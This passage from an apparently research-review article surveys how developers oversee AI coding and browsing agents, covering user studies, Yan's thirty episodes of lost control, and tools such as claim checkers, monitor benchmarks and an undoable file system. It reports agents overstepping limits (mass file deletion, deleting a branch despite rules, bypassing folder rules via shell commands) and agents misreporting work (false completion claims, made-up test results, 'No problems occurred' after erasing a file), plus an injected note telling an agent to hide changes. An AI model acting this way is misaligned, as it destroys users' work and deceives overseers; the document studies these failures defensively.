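Users of the code editor Cursor have made similar complaints. In *Chat now hides code changes. Only shows file*, a user objects that the chat lists the changed files but no longer shows the changes. *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* reports missing file names as a bug, and Cursor's support staff suspected an add-on that made a large number of tool calls. The same information can therefore be missing by design in one product and because of a bug in another, and the user has no way to tell which. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares how its own agent, Qwen Code, and Claude Code let users switch between short and full output. Qwen Code saves the user's choice, while Claude Code loses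 it on restart.

### How often an agent should stop and ask

A check-in interrupts the developer, unlike a line on the screen, because the agent stops and waits for an answer. In the *Hedwig* survey of 21 developers, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years, most preferred check-ins at milestones or only when something risky came up.

The survey suggests that experienced developers want an agent to distinguish routine steps from important ones, which neither a full list of files nor a bare count does. It doesn't settle the argument about file names, because it was about interruptions. Even a well-timed check-in at the first milestone would come too late for someone who wants to catch a mistake within three seconds.

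*Hedwig* also presents a tool that tries to make this distinction. The tool estimates the risk of each action from factors such as the size of the change, how sensitive the code is and how often the developer has rejected similar actions. It approves low-risk actions silently and lists them in a summary at the end of the session. It also approves medium-risk actions, but shows a line about each one. It stops and asks the developer only about the riskiest actions.

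A small test compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two jobs involving 11 changes. Hedwig worked from an invented history of a cautious developer's decisions, and Claude Code from the same preferences written as instructions. A language model judged that four of the changes called for a check-in. Hedwig checked in six times and caught all four. Claude Code checked in twice and silently made two changes that its instructions had told it to raise first. With an easygoing developer's history, no check-ins were needed, but Hedwig made four and Claude Code made none. The test is too small to show which tool is better, but it illustrates that Hedwig's software can stop an action, whereas a written instruction works only if the model follows it.

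### Thirty cases of lost control

People often can't tell which kind of protection they have. *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, by the independent researcher Ting Yan, examines what happened when they relied on the wrong kind. Its cases come from public bug reports for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Yan selected the reports in two rounds. The first search found 137 reports of faults in Claude Code and Codex. Yan picked 16 that looked informative, without recording why, and used 13 of them. The second search added Gemini CLI and found 1,161 reports, including the original 16. A script ranked them by whether they mentioned a serious action, an expectation about control, and an attempt to stop or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports and used 15. To qualify, a report had to describe the user's goal, what the user expected to control, and an event with real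 consequences. It also had to show either that the agent had apparently crossed a boundary or that an attempt to stop it or recover had failed. One discussion described three people's experiences, so the 28 reports yielded 30 episodes.

Yan then sorted the episodes by the gap between what the user had relied on and what the software enforced.

| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | For three days, a "demo mode" for sharing a screen kept a user's hooks and permission settings switched off, and the tool's self-check found nothing wrong. |
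| A written instruction that the user treated as an enforced rule | 5 | A user told Gemini CLI to list old notes before deleting them, and it deleted thousands of current ones. |
| A capability the user did not know about | 5 | The software gave the model the user's sign-in email address, which then appeared in ten commits. |
| A broken control that the user had understood correctly | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, then deleted a branch of the code twice. |

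Yan concludes that more reliable controls would prevent few of these failures, and that people mainly need to see what each control covers. This is plausible, but the split between 17 and 3 depends on Yan's fine judgements. Yan did all the sorting, using categories proposed partly by an AI assistant, and skipped a planned second pass to check for consistency. For example, if the documentation leads a user to expect a rule to apply everywhere in a folder, and it applies only sometimes, the user could reasonably call the control broken, but Yan would count it as unclear enforcement.

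In 16 of the episodes, people noticed the problem only after it had done damage. In nine they noticed during the action, and in five they noticed after it but before any further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began, but this is largely a result of how Yan chose the episodes, since a problem that someone stopped in advance would have had no real consequences to report. The other figures can't be turned into rates, because people are probably more likely to report a fault that has harmed them, and Yan deliberately looked for well-documented cases.

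Noticing a problem in time did not always help. When users tried to intervene, they fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the other eight, they did not try or the outcome is unclear from the report. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then reverted the files without checking whether they contained unsaved work. The chief technology officer therefore needs the agent to stop without making further changes, as well as to show file names early.

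### An old history, a false error and missing rules

In the best-documented episode, users of Codex's desktop app found that when they resumed an interrupted task, the history on the screen jumped back to an earlier point. Their later work was still in the saved transcript, but anyone who trusted the screen might have repeated it.

When a task resumes, the app reads the transcript's numbered records backwards to find where the task left off, skipping any it can't decode. One kind of record stores how much of their allowance the user has used. The decoder accepted only integers in that field, so it rejected values such as 82.0.

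Suppose the last record is number 40 and contains this value. The app skips it and finds number 39, so it gives the next new record the number 40, which is already taken. After such a clash, the displayed history stopped advancing, although the app kept saving new work.

In one report's test, a decimal value reproduced the fault but a whole number did not. Yan confirmed the explanation in Codex's code. A maintainer pointed to a fix, which the project adopted on 2 September 2026. The fix prevents new cases but does not repair a history that is already stuck, so affected users had to edit the saved files by hand.

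In the second episode, one part of Codex's app server showed an error after another part had already completed the change. Trying again is the natural response to an error, and here it created duplicate work. A false report of failure can do as much harm as a false claim of success, which developers have already learned to be wary of. If the online shop's agent sends a customer a refund and the display shows an error, a second attempt may send the money again.

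In the third episode, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in particular folders of a project, expecting them to apply whenever the agent worked there. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its reading tool. But in Auto Mode, Claude Code instructed the agent to prefer general-purpose shell commands for reading and writing files, so the agent edited files without loading the rules, with no warning to the user.

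One of these commands put an invisible character into a text file. The user saved the damaged file to the project's history, uploaded it and backed it up. Several days later, Git, which tracks changes to the project, began treating the file as non-text, and the user discovered the problem. Restoring the backup brought the damage back because the backup also contained the invisible character.

Another user's controlled test confirmed that the rules loaded only when the agent used the reading tool. The rules might not have prevented the damage, since the agent could have ignored them or they might not have covered this mistake. Still, the affected user had lost a protection without warning because of a seemingly technical choice between two tools. In February, Anthropic had changed Claude Code's instructions to steer the model towards the dedicated tools, so the rules might have loaded more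 often then.

Anthropic had also added a hook in March that runs whenever Claude Code loads a file of rules. A careful user could have used it to keep a list of the rules that loaded. But the hook does nothing when a file fails to load, so the user would have had to notice a missing entry.

Software can mislead the agent as well as the user. In another of Yan's episodes, Claude Code attached a note to a tool's output with a false claim that the user or a formatting program had changed some files, and an instruction not to tell the user. A subagent suspected an attack and checked the files again. A less suspicious agent could have believed the claim and repeated it, or left the supposed changes out of its report as instructed.

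### Which saved record is correct

In the Codex reports, the saved transcript was right even though the display was wrong, but users can't always rely on this. Another Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown, finished the work and carried on. After two restarts, the newer conversation had disappeared, and the app showed an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user decided not to press it, because rerunning the old step might have repeated its effects.

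Claude Code has lost records too. In August, Anthropic fixed a fault that could silently overwrite a session's transcript when a change of folder moved another session onto a transcript with the same ID. An agent doesn't write its own action log, but it might alter it, since the agent often runs on the computer that stores the log. In version 2.1.205, Anthropic added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with transcript files.

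Which record to trust depends on what the developer wants to know. The payment company's records are better evidence of a refund than anything on the developer's computer. To check the state of the code, the developer can inspect the files and compare them with the project's history. A transcript is most useful for finding out what the agent tried to do and in what order. The display is usually the least reliable, because it shows only a selection from the other records and can add errors of its own. Checking several records takes time, and people may not realise they need to, since an outdated history can look normal.

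### Yan's proposals

Yan draws three design requirements from the episodes and presents them as ideas to test.

The first is to show where a permission applies. When a user hands over a task, the interface should show which part of the software enforces each limit, which actions it covers, how long it lasts and what can switch it off. The user with the folder rules would then have seen that those rules covered the reading tool but not shell commands. Showing all this for every limit would recreate the crowded screen Cherny was trying to avoid, so designers would probably have to highlight limits that have stopped working or that the agent is about to bypass.

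The same information would help when a tool blocks too much. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval. It still refused to delete files they had explicitly told it to delete, and the only explanation was "blocked by policy". A hidden per-task setting overrode the visible one. Yan wants tools to explain such refusals and let the user approve that particular action.

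The second requirement is that, after a stop, the interface should show which actions the agent completed and which it cancelled. If the user tries again, the software should recognise changes it has already made and not repeat them, which would have prevented the duplicate work after the false error. A scheduled task should show how many times it has run and when it will end. One user had limited an hourly task to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs, although nobody else confirmed that count.

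The third is to state what a recovery will restore. Before offering a "Continue" button, a tool should show which steps it would repeat. It should also treat the conversation, the files and any outside systems separately, since restoring an old conversation does not undo a refund that has already been issued.

Yan has not built or tested an interface that meets these requirements, though other researchers have tested different ways of showing an agent's work. Some people in the episodes had already made their own changes. One added a hook to check everything that subagents write, and another moved their rules to where the agent would always load them. Most of the reports end there, so it is unclear whether these precautions worked or how long people kept them.

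## Experiments on finding mistakes from an agent's record

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final report refers to only about one action in eleven, so people who want to find its mistakes usually need a fuller record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find mistakes in the trace of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that several of the researchers had helped to build. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

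One side of Magentic-UI's screen shows the user's request, the planned steps, a description of each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the browser live and keeps screenshots. Users can click an icon beside an action to see the matching screenshot, and a final answer appears when the job ends. Unlike the entries in an action log, the descriptions of actions can be wrong about what the agent did.

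### What people missed in the full trace

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once, as people with several agents might. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser, or try again if a job went wrong.

The easiest job was putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, which went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

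The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

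Most participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. That catches absurd results, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, because the resulting total looks as reasonable as the real one. Participants who noticed a problem did not always act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

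Some participants had good reason to accept an error. One asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and thought that was probably good enough.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the trace. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined returning to a finished job and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Each summary linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was still available.

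The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots. The specification has a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, such as that a train ticket is for a Friday, and a list of assumptions the agent made, such as that a museum member won't bring guests. It leaves out most of the process.

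| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but this is weak evidence that it is the best design. It beat the flowchart by six judgements on wrong answers, and each design came with different questions, so its questions may have been easier. Participants also spent the most time with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of its advantage may come from that extra checking.

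Another difficulty is that the scoring differed between designs. Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other designs.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was false. If the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, so did the specification. For the pizza order, a specification made this way would have shown all three items as met.

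### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this reason, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get the wrong answer because it misreads a page or forgets to set a filter. In a flowchart, the box for that step looks the same whether or not the agent made a mistake. Suppose the process looks sensible for 95% of an agent's right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Someone who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, and then sees a sensible process, should raise that estimate only to 53% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85)). People seem to raise it much further, perhaps because a colleague who explains a sensible method has usually also carried it out with some care.

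An outline of the process helps when the plan is missing a step. In one task, an agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone recommended by at least three people with children. A participant rejected the agent's answer because no step involved reading the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. But the outline would not show that the agent had misunderstood a review.

Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way, because a display shows the pages the agent used but not the ones it overlooked. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Another recognized the problem, saying "We can only validate by the path they go through", and liked the list of assumptions because it showed what else the agent could have done.

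Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested persuasion with more people, but used exam problems instead of agents' work. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight AI answers each to science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly, but most of the problems were too hard for them to solve themselves.

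| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their data don't fully support this for the reasoning, which didn't help people reject wrong answers but didn't lead them to accept more of them either. Only arguments on both sides clearly helped people reject wrong answers. That improvement was seven percentage points in groups of 25 people, so the experiment needs repeating.

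When participants rated the model's reasoning as helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those they accepted were wrong. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 36%. Participants were therefore more likely to accept an answer when they felt they understood how the model had reached it, though they may also have rated the reasoning as helpful because they already believed the answer. They gave the highest helpfulness ratings to the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written these afterwards and they contained no information about how the first model had reached its answer.

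### A display that raised confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built their final design around the specification, but attached it to the full trace so that people could still see the process. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent had not found out whether it was met. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots.

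Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with Magentic-UI's original trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The answers came from real runs of the agent with GPT-5, and the researchers again wrote the summaries by hand. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Result | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
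| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new display.

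The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives a medium effect of 0.65. The effect on overall accuracy was 0.18, below the threshold for a small effect.

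The largest effect, 0.85, was on people's confidence when they missed an error. On the researchers' scale, their average confidence was between 3 ("somewhat confident") and 4 ("moderately confident") with the original trace, and close to 5 ("quite confident") with the new display.

With 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from 0.01 to 1.88 for the rise in confidence, so the rise could be negligible or very large. The interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so there could be a large improvement that the study was too small to detect. These calculations also treat the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from at most 12 people.

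There are plausible reasons why a clearer display might make people more confident but no more accurate. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed, because they were easy to see and followed the trace even when the trace was wrong. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as sums or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In one task, the agent had to name the members of Apple's board who did not hold top executive posts at their companies when they joined. It correctly named Susan Wagner but left out two others. Correct evidence about Wagner, however much there was, would not reveal the omission. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right but had to trust that the search was complete.

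Many participants redid the job themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. People probably wouldn't do this at work, because they use an agent to avoid doing the job themselves.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool they built to draw a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded jobs, five with the diagram and five with the agent's ordinary terminal output. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the terminal output.

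The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. The VibeTrace questions were about what had happened, where an error was, or what had caused it. Someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, like a developer investigating a crash, and a good diagram helps them find it. Magentic-UI's users had to suspect that an answer was wrong even though it looked fine, like a developer who has just read "Done, all tests pass".

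### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues put programmers in this second situation. Each of the 36 participants worked on six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed and one with a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

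One function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example in the instructions nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

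| Stage | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| They checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Their check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The most common failure, in 23 cases, was doing only general checks that didn't target the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not see what it meant, as happened with the Royal Majesty's officers, who copied positions from a screen marked DR (dead reckoning).

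Participants were about as confident in their code when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better predicted whether they had caught the defect, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they hadn't. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A team judging the quality of a review might therefore learn more by asking what the reviewer tested than by asking how sure they are.

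The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was high for both, at 4.5 and 4.1.

Seeing the agent fail might make people more careful afterwards. In preliminary interviews, one person recalled that an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that this extra care may fade after a single success.

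This explanation is appealing, but the 11 cases came from just six people. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants fixed 14 of 36, or 39%. The 50% they fixed directly after a failure is only modestly higher, and the striking result is the single success in the small group. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the six people could easily differ from the rest in other ways.

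The second round gives better evidence that people can improve. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted what they found better. Some of this may be specific to the experiment, since one participant concluded from the first three results that there might be "a trap in the questions", and people at work don't usually get such regular feedback.

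*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy in a study of 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they spotted the mistake.

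Some participants also saw a comment explaining the assertion in ordinary language. Accurate comments did not reliably improve their judgements. Compared with no comment, comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, while accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in confidence probably isn't. If agents' reports work the same way, an incomplete report could leave a developer more confident than no report would.

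The studies conflict on whether experience helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Kaufman and colleagues, with more than twice as many participants, found no sign that experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy.

### How developers check at work

In most of these experiments, at least half of the answers or programs were wrong, and participants knew they had to judge them. In real work, an agent is usually right, so people have less reason to look closely and may catch a smaller share of its errors. However, developers know their own software and have more reason to be careful with it. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

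Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who said they checked an agent's work by relying on the plan, the test results and a quick look. They also tended to trust the agent most where they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another had to trust the agent's use of software libraries they had never used. People therefore check unfamiliar work least effectively, because they have more trouble noticing mistakes in it.

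One developer gave two agents the same task and was more confident when their reports agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes, but both may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. The developer also had agents diagram how data moved through large changes, to check whether the main parts were there and properly connected. Like the flowchart in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, such a diagram can reveal a missing part but not one that works incorrectly.

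The developers didn't use these shortcuts for everything. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues' decisions would rely on their knowing exactly how the code worked. But close reading takes up much of the time an agent saves. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had skipped or given up on reading an agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One felt that following it closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

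Many of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tried to reduce how much they would have to check. They agreed on a design with the agent before it wrote any code, or split a job into small pieces that they could test separately. Small pieces make it easier to see what changed and to think of a relevant test. But the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were already single functions, each with written requirements, and participants still failed to fix most of the silent defects.

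## Tools that link an agent's claims to evidence

Most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did some extra checking, but they often didn't check the part that was wrong. Several research groups have built tools to help people check the right things. Most of these tools use records the agent did not write to show what was done and direct people to the few items that need human judgement. The specification display for Magentic-UI also showed people what to check, but it took its facts from the agent's trace and repeated the trace's mistakes.

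### Checking "all tests pass" against the log

The simplest tools check one claim at a time. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a system for messages between agents. A separate service records each agent's tool calls in a log that the agents can't write to. An agent that claims the tests passed, for example, attaches the matching records, and the recipient's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the agent ran the tests itself and told the service the result, the claim stays unproven. It can be proven only if a separate program runs the tests and records the result.

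A tool of this kind could treat the report from the online shop's agent as follows:

| What the log contains | Mark for "all tests pass" |
|---|---|
| Searches of the test files, but no test run | Unproven |
| A full test run with two failures | Failed |
| A full test run that passed, then an edit to the refund code | Unproven |
| A full test run that passed on the final version of the code | Proven |

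Ghosh's system would miss the later edit to the refund code, because it checks only that the tests passed at some point. In a trial with 926 messages, it accepted ten of the 712 false ones. In all ten cases, the tests had passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender had cited the earlier pass. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the latest pass for each required check must be for the final version of the code.

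Other tools compare more of the report with the log. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software around the agent issues a signed receipt for every tool call. If the agent reports five search results and the receipt records three, the system flags the mismatch. It can also list calls that the agent left out of its report. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses simple programs to check whether a particular tool call took place and whether its effect is visible in the final state. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate checker. These would probably include "I fixed the double charge", because no single log entry can show whether it is true.

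Claims of success are a good place to start when checking an agent's report against the evidence. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with their recorded actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In four of those, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or unfinished work conflicted with the records.

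An agent's claim that its tests passed can be true and still mislead if the tests check the wrong thing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at coding tasks. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. About half of those runs (93) used the project's own test suite, so a log checker would have confirmed that the tests passed, even though the work was wrong. The others used a script the agent had written or a narrower set of tests, and a checker could at least have shown the developer which tests were run.

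Checking for missing test runs helps little if agents nearly always run tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 13 confirmed cases in which a coding agent claimed more than it had achieved. In all 288 steps where the tool calls were readable, the agent had run the tests before its final message, so a warning about missing tests would not have appeared in any of them.

### Finding decisions the agent did not mention

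A claim checker starts from what the agent wrote, so it can miss a decision the agent never mentioned. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a second language model, the monitor, to look for decisions the user should confirm. To help the monitor, they built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which organises a project's code or the history of a session. An ordinary program builds the graph by fixed rules, and only the monitor interprets it.

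One of their examples is a changed scoring rule. A project's documentation specifies that an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, but the code now accepts answers with a similar meaning. Suppose the new code calculates how similar two answers are and returns "correct" if the result is above 0.8. The program would build the graph from four kinds of element:

- Evidence is a small piece of the code, such as one statement, with its file and line numbers. One piece calculates the similarity, another compares it with 0.8, and a third returns "correct".
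- A behaviour joins the pieces that produce one result. Here the condition is a similarity above 0.8, the operation is the calculation, and the result is "correct".
- A scope collects the behaviours that belong together, usually because they are in the same function. In this case it is the scoring function.
- A link connects two scopes when one calls the other or passes data to it. The scoring function might pass its results to a function that ranks the competitors.

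The program then finds the functions that the documentation mentions, adds their direct neighbours in the graph, and shows their code beside the matching passages of documentation. The monitor's input now includes "exact match" next to a similarity threshold. The monitor should report the change, cite the lines and ask the user whether the new rule is acceptable. It can also point out that the change affects the ranking.

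In a session history, a piece of evidence is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. A behaviour groups the user's request with the agent's actions and response, and a scope is a task. This puts a claim such as "all tests pass" next to the commands the agent ran for that request.

### Testing the monitors

To test monitors, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which has three parts with 100 examples each.

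- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements, usually four or five, from a project's documentation and left the code alone. The monitor has to find the rules that the code still follows but the documentation no longer mentions.
- In SilentSwap, they left the documentation alone and changed five behaviours in the code, as in the scoring example. The project's existing tests still pass after all five changes.
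- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the developer objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that prompted the objection.

All the scores run from 0 to 1. For SpecGAP, each of the monitor's findings scores 1 point if it fully matches a deleted requirement and 0.5 if it partly matches one. Precision is the total points divided by the number of findings, and recall is the total points divided by the number of deleted requirements. The semantic F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For example, if five requirements were deleted and a monitor reports eight findings, of which three match fully and one matches partly, the total is 3.5 points. Precision is then 0.44, recall is 0.70 and F1 is 0.54.

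SilentSwap's localization score measures how closely the lines the monitor cites overlap with the changed lines. Its change correctness score is 1 if the monitor correctly explains all five changes, 0.5 if it explains four, and 0 otherwise. For FeedbackTrace, verification point alignment measures how well the monitor describes the decision. The evidence hit rate is the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one piece of evidence that reviewers selected.

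Sun and colleagues tested eight models. The table gives three models' scores without the graph and then with it.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP, semantic F1 | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.372 |
| SilentSwap, localization | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.262 → 0.492 |
| SilentSwap, change correctness | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
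| FeedbackTrace, verification point alignment | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| FeedbackTrace, evidence hit rate | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.54 → 0.60 |

The graph helped most with locating changed lines, where all eight models improved. It helped these three models much less with explaining the changes. In the real sessions, it led them to the right evidence in only four to six more sessions out of 100, which could be chance. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

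Sun and colleagues also checked whether three of the monitors already had the relevant evidence in view when they failed. The evidence was in view in at least 69% of the failures in SpecGAP and SilentSwap, and in all of the failures in FeedbackTrace. Better searching would therefore fix only a minority of the failures.

FeedbackTrace's decisions all come from developers' objections, so it can't show whether a monitor would find decisions that developers overlook. AgentMonBench also tests models rather than people, so it is unclear whether developers would catch more mistakes with a monitor.

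In a more practical trial, Sun and colleagues connected the graph to Codex and ran five research tasks, once with it and once without. One task ended with a live check of an outside service, which passed only because the software reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Without the graph, Codex reported that the check had passed, but with it, Codex found a record of zero live requests and reported that the connection was still unverified. A tool that looked only for a passing check would have accepted the first report.

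The graph-based review exposed the main problem in all five tasks, but the researchers had based the tasks on known failures, so the result can't be used as a success rate. Codex was also reviewing its own work. The evidence came from code and execution records, but Codex still interpreted that evidence.

### File systems that show and undo changes

A log may record a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording the effects in the file system, the part of the operating system that reads and writes files.

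They first analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security weaknesses or ways to exploit them. Among the reports of harm or exploits that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. These percentages are shares of public reports, not of ordinary sessions.

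In 52 of the reports, a safety filter judged a command by its wording. A filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop a Python program from deleting the same file. In 80 reports, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid constant approval requests.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that lists the files each command created, changed, renamed or deleted. It keeps these changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after every command so that the agent can go back, and the abandoned steps stay in the record. Restoring files can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS pauses any program that tries to open a protected file and asks the user for permission. The agent can't approve its own requests or accept its own changes.

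If the online shop's agent ran a script that also rewrote the refund code, YoloFS would list the refund file even if neither the command nor the agent's report mentioned it.

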